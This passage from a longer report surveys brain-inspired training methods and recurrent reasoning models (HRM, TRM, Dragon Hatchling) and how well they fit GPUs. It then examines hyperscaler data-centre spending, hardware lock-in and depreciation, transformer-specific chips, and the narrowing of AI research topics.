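Chen tested this with large images on a laptop GPU with 8 gigabytes of memory. With a batch of 128, plain backpropagation ran out of memory and fell to 14 images per second, while forward-forward used 7.9 gigabytes and processed 138. But when backpropagation handled the batch in two halves and added up the weight changes, it used only 4.2 gigabytes and processed 157. Splitting the batch would presumably reduce forward-forward's memory use too, but the test still undermines the argument that training on small GPUs requires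 forward-forward, at least at this scale.

### A core for every unit

Predictive coding might perform better on a chip designed for it. Oh (2026), in *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation*, proposed a digital design in which every unit has its own small processor core that stores the unit's activity and incoming weights. Updating a unit with J connections to the layer above and K to the layer below takes a number of clock cycles proportional to J + K. Because all cores work at once, a dense layer of n units, between layers of the same size, can be updated in a number of cycles proportional to n. A processor that handled one connection at a time would need a number proportional to n².

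The design uses a variant of predictive coding that changes the weights at every step, so no central controller has to switch between settling and learning. In Oh's tests, a Python model of the equations reduced its errors on five small regression tasks, measured on its training data, and a layout for a small network passed the standard design checks. Nobody has manufactured the chip or measured its speed and energy use, and Oh describes the results for larger networks as theoretical.

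The title's claim about backpropagation is also stronger than the comparison supports. The design needs n cycles instead of n² because it has n multipliers per layer, and backpropagation on n multipliers would get the same speedup. GPUs already process many connections at once. The design's more distinctive advantage is that each core stores its own weights. A GPU spends nearly all its time fetching weights when it multiplies a large matrix by a single vector, and this design would avoid that.

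The drawback of this design would be the amount of wiring. Each core needs at least 2J + 2K connections. If J and K are both 4,096, that is 16,384 per core, or about 67 million for a layer of 4,096 cores. Errors would also still move one layer per step.

An analog chip could go further by letting voltages or currents settle by themselves. Goemaere and colleagues estimate that such a chip could run the equivalent of millions of steps per second on very little power, so a large T would add little time or energy. No such chip exists for predictive coding, and noise would be a problem. But noise is also a problem for backpropagation on analog hardware, because the backward pass has to match the forward pass closely. Qi and colleagues give this as a reason to study local rules.

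### Chips or results

Forward-forward runs on a GPU at about the same speed as backpropagation, but it is less accurate with the same network and settings, which is its main disadvantage. A new chip might save energy but would not close the accuracy gap. Chen suggests that many improvements to forward-forward partly replace the information that backpropagation passes between layers, though the experiments don't test this directly.

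The GPU accounts for much of predictive coding's computational overhead, but not all of it. A GPU has to compute each settling step, which a physical system could perform by itself. The minimum of L steps comes from locality, however, and would remain on any chip that connects only neighboring layers.

Slow settling also made predictive coding hard to study, as slow processors once did for deep networks. If a network needs 100,000 steps to settle, researchers will usually stop early and may never see what the complete method can do. This is the best argument that the hardware lottery has held predictive coding back.

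ePC made that experiment much cheaper, and so far it has not revealed an advantage. On standard image tasks the best versions of predictive coding match backpropagation, often by making nearly the same weight changes, so a GPU user pays more for the same result. Innocenti notes that experiments have not consistently confirmed the claimed benefits, such as faster training.

The evidence is weaker for tasks where backpropagation does less well. Goemaere and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which predictive coding did better at learning from a continuous stream of data and at learning new tasks in sequence, but they didn't test either in deep networks, where the benefit might disappear. Such tasks would also suit a chip like Oh's, because learning from one example at a time rules out the batches that make a GPU fast.

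## Small brain-inspired models trained on ordinary GPUs

Local learning rules change how a network learns, but several recent models keep backpropagation, at least in part, and borrow other traits from the brain, such as feedback loops, activity at several speeds, and connections that strengthen with use. All of them were trained on standard GPUs, so a brain-inspired design isn't necessarily a poor fit for the hardware. It is less clear whether the brain-like parts produce the models' good results on puzzles, and whether those results carry over to language.

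### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) comes from Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, start from the observation that higher regions of the brain work on longer timescales than lower ones and guide them through feedback loops. HRM has a fast module for details and a slow module for planning, and each keeps its own state. Both are ordinary four-layer transformers. If x is the puzzle, z_L the fast state and z_H the slow state, the updates are

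z_L = f_L(z_L + z_H + x)

z_H = f_H(z_H + z_L)

In the main experiments, the program works through a puzzle as follows:

1. The fast module updates its state twice while the slow state stays fixed.
2. The slow module updates its state once.
3. The program repeats steps 1 and 2, then reads a draft answer from the slow state.
4. During training, it compares the draft with the right answer, adjusts the weights, and starts another round from the current states. A puzzle gets up to 16 rounds.

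Sixteen rounds amount to 384 layers of computation, although the model stores only eight layers of weights.

To save memory, Wang and colleagues send the error back through only the last update of each module instead of using full backpropagation through time. They argue that this is more brain-like, because the brain is unlikely to replay its full history, and that it suits GPUs better, because storing that history forces small batches that leave a GPU underused.

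HRM's recurrence also suits the GPU because, unlike an LSTM, HRM takes in its whole input at once and loops over its layers. A batch of 768 Sudoku grids with 81 cells each supplies about 62,000 vectors at every step, roughly 200 times as many as an H100 needs to reach its peak speed.

The model, HRM, has 27 million weights, and Wang and colleagues trained it from scratch on about 1,000 examples per type of task. Its best-known result is on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that each show two or three pairs of colored grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then has two attempts to apply it to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3% on the public test puzzles. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger model, scored 34.5%, and an ordinary transformer of HRM's size with the same training scored 21.0%. The 1,000 examples don't include the altered copies of each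 puzzle, with rotated grids or swapped colors, that HRM also trained on.

Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the brain. After training, the slow module's activity varied along about 90 dimensions and the fast module's along about 30, a ratio of 3.0. An untrained HRM showed no such gap. The corresponding ratio between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex is about 2.25. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational, so it doesn't show that the hierarchy causes HRM's good scores.

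### ARC Prize's test of the hierarchy

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the hierarchy directly in August 2025. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which ARC Prize called impressive for such a small model. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored 2%.

ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with a single transformer of the same size and left the rest of the program unchanged. Without tuning, the transformer scored within about 5 points of HRM and used less computation. The outer loop of repeated drafts mattered far more. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. Models trained with up to 16 rounds beat a model trained with one by more than 15 points, even when both had only one round to answer.

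The analysis also found that HRM can't solve a new puzzle without further training. Its input is a grid and an identifier for the puzzle, without the example pairs, so it has to learn during training which rule belongs to each identifier. The training data therefore includes the test puzzles' example pairs, but not their answers. When ARC Prize trained the model on only those example pairs, without 560 other puzzles, it scored 31%, compared with 41% with the full training set. So most of its ability came from fitting the particular puzzles it had to solve. It was also expensive to run, at $1.48 per puzzle, because every test includes a training run.

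Sudoku tests show that the result is narrow. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that an HRM trained on 9 × 9 grids solved 63.5% of new 9 × 9 puzzles but none of the much easier 4 × 4 ones, and could not run on 16 × 16 grids.

### Better scores with less biology

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, kept HRM's loop but dropped the biological justification for it. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one two-layer network instead of HRM's two four-layer networks. The slow state holds the current answer, the fast state holds scratch work, and the same network updates both.

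The table compares these models with an ordinary transformer and with a later version that needs only one state. The ARC-AGI scores are for the public puzzles.

| Model | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Very hard Sudokus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% | 55.0% |
| TRM | 5–7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% | 87.4% |
| Single-state version | 5–7 million | 50.0% | 8.3% | 91.2% |

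One of TRM's most valuable changes, sending the error back through seven updates instead of two, made training less brain-like. This raised accuracy on Sudoku from 56.5% to 87.4%, but it takes more memory, and longer loops did not fit in the GPU's memory. Training on the ARC-AGI puzzles took about three days on four H100s.

These scores were remarkable for such small networks, but larger systems already scored much higher. Jolicoeur-Martineau's own comparison includes a program built on the language model Grok-4 that scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1. TRM is small partly because it had little training data. Doubling the number of layers lowered its Sudoku accuracy to 79.5%, probably because the larger network memorized the 1,000 training puzzles. Like HRM, TRM answers up to 1,000 altered copies of each ARC-AGI puzzle and chooses its final answer by vote. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar,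 Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) traced part of TRM's score to this procedure.

Later work supports ARC Prize's conclusion that the loop contributes most to HRM's performance. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), simple looped transformers corrected their answers round by round much as HRM did, while a transformer without the loop still had more than 30 wrong cells per grid.

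But one part of the brain analogy, the use of several timescales, may hold up. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, built the single-state version in the table. Each number in its state is a running average of the network's outputs. The fastest numbers keep only the latest output, the slowest average over about 49 steps, and the program reads the answer from the slower half. Accuracy on Sudoku was 55.0% without averaging, 81.9% with one speed for every number, and 91.2% with the full range of speeds. Having several timescales therefore helped, although the model didn't need separate modules for them. Running averages also take little compute on a GPU.

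### HRM as a language model

Sapient and researchers at MIT have tested the design outside puzzles, in a language model with a billion weights. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast and slow modules, with three fast updates for each slow one. It adds normalization steps to keep the loop stable, and over the course of training it increases the number of updates it propagates the error back through from two to five.

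Training took 46 hours on 16 H100s and cost about $1,472. Based on the paper's estimate of 10²¹ FLOPs, each GPU ran at about 38% of its peak speed, a hardware penalty of about 2.6. That is not far from the penalty of 1.9 that Google measured for an ordinary transformer on its TPUs, so the brain-inspired structure made the model little or no worse a fit for the hardware.

The model scored 60.7% on the MMLU exam questions. This is close to the scores of open models with 2 to 7 billion weights, which used 96 to 432 times as much computation for training. Most of that saving came from how Wang and colleagues trained the model, not from its architecture. They trained only on pairs of questions and answers, scored the model only on the answers, and let it read each question as a whole instead of from left to right. They also trained an ordinary transformer in each of these ways with the same amount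 of computation. The table gives the MMLU scores.

| Training method | Transformer | HRM-Text |
|---|---|---|
| Predict questions and answers | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| Predict answers only | 47.7% | 50.6% |
| Predict answers only, read each question as a whole | 53.2% | 60.7% |

The training method added 12.6 points to the transformer's score, and the HRM design added another 7.6. HRM scored about 4 points higher than a transformer with 3 billion weights trained with the same amount of computation. This is a real gain for a brain-inspired structure on a general test, but modest compared with the headline figures. The comparison also excludes the computation other AI models used to produce the worked answers in some of the training data.

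TRM's main simplification, sharing one network between the two states, did not carry over to language. A shared model with a billion weights, run with fewer loops to keep the computation equal, trained unstably. It scored 67.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 84.5% for HRM-Text. A shared model with 0.6 billion weights trained stably but needed about twice the computation to do about as well.

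HRM-Text loops through the same weights for each token it generates, which takes about four times as much arithmetic as a single pass. It therefore saves more memory than computation. Wang and colleagues have not tested the design with more than 1 billion weights.

### Dragon Hatchling

The company Pathway took the opposite route and started from a theory of neurons. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, describe a network in which neurons communicate only along their connections. Each connection has a fixed strength, which training sets, and a temporary strength σ, which changes as the model reads. The temporary strengths follow a rule that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, often summed up as "neurons that fire together wire together":

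change in σ(i, j) = y(i) × x(j)

When neuron j becomes active right after neuron i, the connection between them strengthens, and later activity passes through it more easily. These temporary strengths are the model's working memory.

Storing the connection strengths directly would take a lot of memory. A network of 32,768 neurons has about 1.07 billion possible connections, and each layer needs its own table of temporary strengths. Pathway's GPU version avoids building these tables by compressing the activity of all neurons into 256 numbers and then expanding it again, so neurons communicate through a shared summary instead of individual connections. The fixed strengths become three dense matrices with a total of 25 million weights, and each layer's working memory shrinks to about 8 million numbers. The memory update becomes a form of linear attention, which a GPU can compute in parallel.

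This version keeps the Hebbian memory and sparse activity. A function that sets negative values to zero leaves only about 5% of neurons active, even though training doesn't penalize activity. But this version lacks separate connections and learns its fixed connection strengths by backpropagation. The simple GPU program also doesn't use the sparsity to reduce computation.

Kosowski and colleagues openly describe how hardware shaped their design, an example of the hardware lottery within a single project. They chose a version that they knew how to train on a GPU, which made experiments 100 to 100,000 times more cost-effective than with versions they could train only on CPUs. They note that some of the other versions might learn better than a transformer, but nobody knows whether they would, because testing them at scale is so expensive.

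With between 10 million and 1 billion weights, Dragon Hatchling performed about as well as GPT-2-style transformers on language and translation tasks. In the translation test, a version with extra gates matched the transformer at every size. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and modern transformers are stronger. Dragon Hatchling also did more computation with the same number of weights, because it reuses them in every layer. With ten layers, it uses each weight ten times as often per token as an ordinary transformer does.

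### The model behind the Live Science report

In August 2026, Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* covered BDH-CQ, a 150-million-weight successor to Dragon Hatchling. Its developers say it costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. Language models usually reason by writing out intermediate steps. Zuzanna Stamirowska, Pathway's chief executive, told Lorica (2026) in *What Comes After Transformers?* that this is not the best way.

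*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that first reads a puzzle's example pairs one after another, updating its recurrent memory after each. It then works on the question by updating an internal state several times, and writes out only the final grid. Its weights don't change, so unlike HRM and TRM it can attempt a new puzzle without retraining. Its remaining brain-like traits are the recurrent memory and the repeated state updates. Pathway keeps the exact update rules secret, so it is hard to tell what the company changed to suit the GPU.

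BDH-CQ scored 29.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and took about 0.85 seconds per puzzle on an H200 GPU, which costs $0.0007 at $3 per hour. GPT-5.6 Luna at its low setting scored 34.2% for $0.04, or about $0.008 after a price cut, which gives the factor of 11. There are several problems with this comparison:

- OpenAI's model scored higher.
- The cost of BDH-CQ covers only renting the GPU, while the cost of Luna is a commercial price.
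- Luna is a general language model, whereas Engdahl and colleagues trained BDH-CQ on puzzles like those in the test.
- ARC Prize tests commercial models on hidden puzzles, and HRM's score fell by 9 points when it moved from public to hidden ones.
- Another experiment in the same paper lists $0.00265 per puzzle for the same score, which would reduce the factor from 11 to about 3.

Co-authors from outside Pathway reproduced the score without access to the weights. The model sorted up to five colored bars by length almost perfectly, but got only 1 of 24 outputs right with eight bars. It learned to move a pattern and, in some cases, to swap two of its colors, but it never did both together in 72 attempts. All of these tests use colored grids, so the cost advantage is unproven for other kinds of tasks.

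The paper's only evidence at the scale of current language models is one sentence, in which Engdahl and colleagues report that early pretraining runs with 1 billion to 600 billion weights followed transformer-like scaling laws. The largest model would be nearly the size of DeepSeek-V3, and training it would show that GPUs can run such a design at full scale. But they give no test scores or training costs for these runs, and a model that only matches the transformer's scaling would need at least as much computation to reach the same ability.

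## Money already spent on data centers

Pathway built the version of its network that it could train on GPUs, and any company that wants to try a new design at full scale faces a similar choice. A few companies own the largest data centers and have filled them with accelerators bought mainly to run transformers. They might ignore a method that needs different machines, even if it is better, because they have already spent so much on these.

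### The size of the build-out

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital expenditure (spending on buildings, machines and other lasting assets) that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta report to investors. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They spent about $250 billion in all of 2024.

| Company | Spent in Q3 2026 ($ billion) | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
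|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | About 45 | Over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | Over 210 | Over 640 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's quarterly figure is the total minus the other three companies' figures. Not all of the money goes to AI. Amazon's figure, for instance, includes warehouses, and $51.1 billion of it went to AWS, its cloud business. Most of the equipment is very new. The four companies spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about a quarter of all the capital expenditure in their history.

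The research firm TrendForce also counts Oracle and four Chinese companies. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that all nine companies' capital spending will total $957 billion in 2026, about twice the 2025 level, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. Some of that growth comes from higher prices. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise by more than 90% in 2027 but shipments by only about 36%, so the average server would cost roughly 40% more. This is partly because newer servers do more work, but TrendForce also attributes the increase to shortages, especially of memory.

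Profits no longer comfortably cover this spending. Over the 12 months to September, the four companies had $62 billion left after capital expenditure, compared with $209 billion a year earlier, and Amazon, Google and Meta each had a shortfall in the latest quarter. The companies are therefore borrowing more. Amazon's long-term debt rose 81% in the first quarter of 2026, to $119 billion, and debt at Google's parent company, Alphabet, rose 111% in the first half of the year, to $98 billion, according to the Chinese news report *继谷歌财报引发抛售潮后，亚马逊、Meta与微软本周将面临投资者的审慎评估* (李, 2026).

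The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank puts these companies' total exposure at just over $4 trillion. This figure combines existing debt with leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and is not an estimate of losses (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*).

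### Increasing returns and the QWERTY dispute

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a simple model of lock-in. Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one by one in random order. Some users naturally prefer A and others B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, a property called increasing returns.

Suppose a user who prefers B would get a value of 10 from it and 6 from A if nobody else used either, and every earlier adopter adds 0.5. The user compares

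6 + 0.5 × (number of A users) with 10 + 0.5 × (number of B users)

and chooses A once it leads by more than 8 users. From then on everybody chooses A, and its lead can only grow. Sooner or later one of the technologies gets such a lead, and the order in which the first users happened to arrive decides which. The winner may be the one that would have been worse if everybody had adopted it. Economists call this dependence on early events path dependence.

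Accelerators have increasing returns because each sale helps pay for the next chip, and each new user may improve a kernel or report a bug.

In 1985, the economic historian Paul David had already given the best-known example of lock-in. Typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew them. David cited US Navy experiments in which the rival Dvorak layout was so much faster that retraining typists paid for itself within ten days.

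Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the QWERTY example in 1990. They argued that the Navy tests were badly designed and that August Dvorak, who had patented the rival layout, had probably been involved in them. A 1956 government study found no benefit from retraining typists on Dvorak's layout, because typists who got the same amount of extra practice on QWERTY improved at least as much. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if a better technology is worth more than the cost of switching, somebody can make money by organizing the switch. They later separated harmless path dependence from two kinds with worse outcomes. In the first, people make a choice that turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known at the time. In the second, people know of a better option that is worth the cost of switching and still fail to take it. They considered only the second a real market failure,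 and thought it rare.

Their reply fits AI better than it fits typing. No single employer could retrain the world's typists, but Google designs its own chips, writes its own framework, trains its own models and owns its data centers. It could move to a better algorithm without waiting for anyone else and would keep most of the benefit. But the reply doesn't cover brain-like methods that no one has tested at scale. Companies can't know whether switching to one would be profitable, so the market won't correct the mistake if they pass over a better method.

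### How long a GPU lasts

How strongly existing machines lock in their owners depends partly on how soon the machines wear out or become obsolete. Accountants spread the cost of a machine over its expected life, a practice called depreciation. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs the company $10,000 a year in its accounts if it is expected to last four years, but $5,000 a year if it is expected to last eight.

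Google generally assumes that servers and networking equipment last six years, which would make the chip cost about $6,700 a year. After three years, the chip would still be worth $20,000 on the company's books. If a new algorithm then made it worthless, the company would have to report a $20,000 loss at once, although it had paid for the chip three years earlier.

Google's capital spending in its latest quarter was $51.4 billion, the vast majority of it on infrastructure. About 65% of the infrastructure spending went to servers and networking and 35% to data centers, which Google depreciates over 7 to 40 years. If all $51.4 billion had gone to infrastructure, the servers and networking bought that quarter would add about $5.6 billion a year to Google's costs until 2032.

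The investor Michael Burry argues that the largest companies assume too long a useful life for their hardware and will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) does not find the companies' useful-life estimates unreasonable. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, says that software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

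The record of older chips supports Cooper and Nadella. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that cloud companies retired NVIDIA's K80, V100 and P100 after about seven, eight and nine years, all for reasons other than failure. In one research cluster, technicians replaced six cards in total, or 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s per year. Zeoli adds that a GPU earns most of its money early in its life. Rajgopal cautions that an old chip that still works was not necessarily worth buying. The three retired models also date from a time when companies bought far fewer GPUs.

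A company that stopped buying GPUs today would therefore have written off nearly all of them by the end of 2032, so those purchases can't lock it in for longer than that. If GPUs still dominate its data centers in 2035, it will be because it kept buying them.

### What should stop a company from switching

Money that a company can't get back, whatever it does next, is a sunk cost, and a rational company ignores it. It should replace a working machine if

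yearly cost of a new machine + its running cost < running cost of the old machine

where both do the same amount of work. The price of the old machine appears nowhere in this rule.

Even so, the rule strongly favors machines that a company already owns, because it has to pay for the new one and not for the old one. Suppose Rajgopal's $40,000 chip draws 1 kilowatt, including cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running it all year costs about $700. A new chip with the same price, power use and four-year life costs $10,700 a year in total, so it has to do more than 15 times as much work before it pays to turn the old chips off and buy new ones for the same job. (Staff, repairs and interest would change this figure, but not the direction.)

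A start-up with a better method on a new kind of chip has to recover the full cost of its chips, while its established rivals can cut their prices almost to the cost of electricity and still do better than if their machines sat idle. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a note on companies that rent out GPUs, likewise bases the lowest price for an hour of computing on the alternative of leaving the rack switched off.

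A new chip needs a much smaller advantage while computing is scarce. If a data center has no spare power, an old chip takes up a place that a better one could use. If a year of the old chip's work sells for $10,700, a chip that does twice as much would bring in an extra $10,700 a year and cost an extra $10,000. Computing is scarce in 2026, and Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. A new kind of chip would therefore currently need to do about 2 times as much work as the old one, and perhaps 15 times as much after a glut.

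Debt is a stronger constraint than the machines themselves. A company with large loans has to make regular payments, so it is reluctant to turn off anything that earns money. Cape Fear Advisors found that the credit agreements of CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, which rent out GPUs, bar them from selling their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. They couldn't simply sell their GPUs to pay for something else, though Google and Microsoft have far more freedom. CoreWeave's lenders assume that a GPU loses its whole value over six years.

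Contracts for future purchases differ from sunk costs because the company has promised the money but not yet spent it. At the end of September 2026, Google had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for the year. It had also agreed to $152 billion in leases that had not yet started and other obligations. The commitments cover equipment, energy and leases, and Google doesn't say how much of the total is for chips. Electricity would be useful for any algorithm.

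Managers may also defend their own past decisions. In an experiment published by the psychologist Barry Staw in 1976, business students divided research money between two parts of a company. Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it more money than students who had inherited the choice. An exercise with students is weak evidence about chief executives, who answer to shareholders, but executives would also have trouble explaining to shareholders a $20,000 write-off on every three-year-old chip.

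### Which parts could run another algorithm

The table lists the main parts of a data center and how useful each would be for a non-transformer algorithm. The figures for how long the parts last are Google's.

| Part | Life in the accounts | Use for a different algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply, cooling, buildings | 7–40 years | Almost complete |
| Network | 6 years | High for dense networks, lower for spiking ones |
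| GPU memory | 6 years | Only together with the GPU |
| GPUs | 6 years | Depends on the hardware penalty |
| Chips for one architecture | No standard figure | Little or none |

The power supply takes the longest to build and is also the easiest part of a data center to reuse for other kinds of computers. A brain-like chip that used less electricity would let the same building run more chips. It is less certain that the network could be reused, because data-center networks work best when they move large blocks of data, while spiking units send each other many tiny messages.

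A manufacturer could put the same memory chips next to a different processor, but the memory in a data center's GPUs is already packaged with the arithmetic units and is hard to reuse. A chip like SpiNNaker2, which relies on its own on-chip memory, would use much less of what memory factories now produce.

In the earlier cases, a GPU owner would lose almost nothing by switching to recurrent layers with a linear update, but most of the chip's value by switching to algorithms that use spikes or scattered zeros. Going by Google's split of infrastructure spending, about a third of the money would stay in use even if a new method could use none of the existing chips or networks.

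### Chips made for one architecture

A chip that runs only transformers would be an extreme case of capital lock-in. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip for running trained transformers that couldn't run convolutional or recurrent networks. Etched estimated that only about 3% of an H100's 80 billion transistors do matrix multiplication, because the H100 has to support every kind of model. A transformer-only chip could fit many more multipliers, and Etched expected eight Sohus to replace 160 H100s. It admitted that if another architecture replaced transformers, "our chips will be useless".

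Etched cited the hardware lottery as a reason for confidence. When a training run costs billions of dollars, testing a new architecture is risky, so laboratories prefer to improve the one they know. Once chips like Sohu were common, a rival architecture would have to run faster on GPUs than transformers ran on Sohu. By Etched's figures, that would have put every other architecture at a further 20-fold disadvantage.

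Etched has moved from chips for specific models to accelerators for a variety of architectures, according to Deutscher's *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (2026). It now sells whole systems of chips, racks and software, which Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) presents as suitable for very large mixture-of-experts models. Etched's August press release, in StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $700 Million at a $21 Billion Valuation* (2026), says the systems already run "non-transformer designs", and Sequoia, an Etched investor, names Mamba. Etched has over $1 billion in contracts and delivered its first rack in July 2026, to the trading firm Jane Street. The company doesn't explain the change, but large models with mostly recurrent layers appeared while it was developing the chip, and a product that couldn't run them would have been hard to sell.

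The Toronto company Taalas makes chips even more specialized than the one Etched had planned. It builds the weights of one trained model into the chip's transistors, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), its first test chip ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small transformer, at almost 17,000 tokens per second. Taalas said this was 73 times as fast as an NVIDIA H200 and used a tenth of the power. The chip can't run any other model. AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in GPUs, agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas and plans to use its chips alongside its own GPUs.

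The Taalas chip may cause little lock-in, even though it is the most rigid. Only two of the chip's 100 or more layers change from one model to the next, and Taalas says a new design is ready for manufacture in about two months. Buyers have to expect to replace the chip whenever they change models, so a new architecture would add little to their costs, provided the other layers suit it. The second Taalas chip is meant for models with about 20 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have.

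Larger chips are also being developed faster than they used to be. *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026) reports that OpenAI's first chip took nine months to develop. Hooker put chip development at two to three years in 2020, and Etched needed three years for its first rack. OpenAI had an experienced partner, Broadcom, and its chip used a familiar kind of arithmetic. A chip designed for scattered zeros or spikes would probably take longer.

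### The DeepSeek shock

NVIDIA's shares fell 17% on January 27, 2025, as investors tried to guess how a cheaper method would affect the value of the hardware in data centers. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. A week earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, a model that reasoned about as well as OpenAI's best public model. R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run used 2,048 NVIDIA GPUs and cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. That figure left out earlier experiments and the price of the machines, but it was still far below what people assumed American companies were paying.

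AI companies bought more chips, although investors had feared they would need fewer. Within two weeks of the fall in NVIDIA's shares, Alphabet and Amazon announced plans to spend about $75 billion and $100 billion in 2025, well above their 2024 levels. By 2026 the four largest spenders were planning to spend almost three times as much as in 2024, and NVIDIA's shares had long since recovered.

The usual explanation is that a lower price increases use. If a task needs a tenth of the GPU time, spending on GPUs still grows if people run more than ten times as many tasks. Meta seems to be counting on something like this. It expects to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, but has still raised the lower end of its spending forecast.

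The shock is an imperfect experiment because nobody knows what the companies would have spent without DeepSeek, and part of the later growth in spending comes from higher prices and new uses for AI. V3 and R1 were also improvements to the transformer, which every laboratory could copy in its existing code. Still, a large efficiency gain on GPUs did not make the big buyers cut back, and their existing chips did not stop them from adopting the improvements.

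Companies would probably be just as willing to adopt a brain-like algorithm that ran well on GPUs, because they would not have to write off their existing machines and could keep using the revenue from them to repay lenders.

The incentives would be the opposite for an algorithm that needed a new chip. Cheaper tasks would no longer raise demand for GPUs, and the price of GPU time would fall toward the cost of electricity. That would first hurt companies such as CoreWeave, which have to repay loans from what they charge for GPU time, and it could set off the chain of losses that the Bank of England worries about. Lenders and GPU owners would have good reasons to hold off on the new chip, and low GPU prices would keep transformers competitive for some years.

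But the size of the build-out would also help such an algorithm. Etched put the cost of a chip project at $50–100 million, at most 1/7,000 of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. It argued that if running a model costs $10 billion, a 1% improvement would pay for a chip designed for that model. By that arithmetic, a company with only modest confidence in a method that might cut costs tenfold could justify paying for a trial chip. The company would first want to see the method work on a model of useful size, and most of the people who could produce that result work on transformers.

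## Concentration of researchers and funding on language models

If nearly everyone who could test a brain-like method at a useful scale works on language models, a good method could go untested for years. Paper counts and hiring records give a rough idea of how far AI research has narrowed.

### Topic diversity since 2012

For *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos collected 1.84 million papers, dated 1986 to August 2020, from a public archive where scientists post work before peer review. They identified the AI papers by their vocabulary and ran a topic model, which groups words that tend to appear together. After dropping generic topics, they had 557 left and measured diversity in three ways.

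"Balance" measures how evenly the papers divide among the topics. Weitzman's measure adds up the distances between topics and ignores how many papers each one has. The Rao–Stirling index uses both kinds of information:

diversity = sum over pairs of topics of (share of one × share of the other × distance between them)

Two topics at a distance of 0.8 score 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 if each has half the papers, but only 0.072 if one has 90% of them. Weitzman's measure is the same in both cases.

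Two measures of topic diversity, balance and Rao–Stirling, rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. The pattern mostly held when Klinger and colleagues changed their definition of AI, used another topic model, or sampled the same number of papers from each year. By these measures, AI research stopped broadening but didn't clearly narrow. The field was also growing very fast, and 60% of its papers date from after 2018, so a topic could lose share and still gain researchers.

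Neural and evolutionary computing, where many brain-inspired methods naturally belong, was one of the categories that lost share. Klinger and colleagues think this is partly because deep learning researchers were publishing under computer vision and language instead.

Papers with a company author were less diverse than the rest on all three measures. Companies concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems and GPU software, and did relatively little work in neural and evolutionary computing. However, the difference between companies and other institutions is uncertain. In a comparison of 188 organizations that adjusted for the number of papers, companies scored lower in all 12 estimates for balance and Rao–Stirling, but only three of the estimates differed clearly from zero by their t-values. The narrowest organizations included MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as well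 as Google and Microsoft.

### Counts of language-model papers

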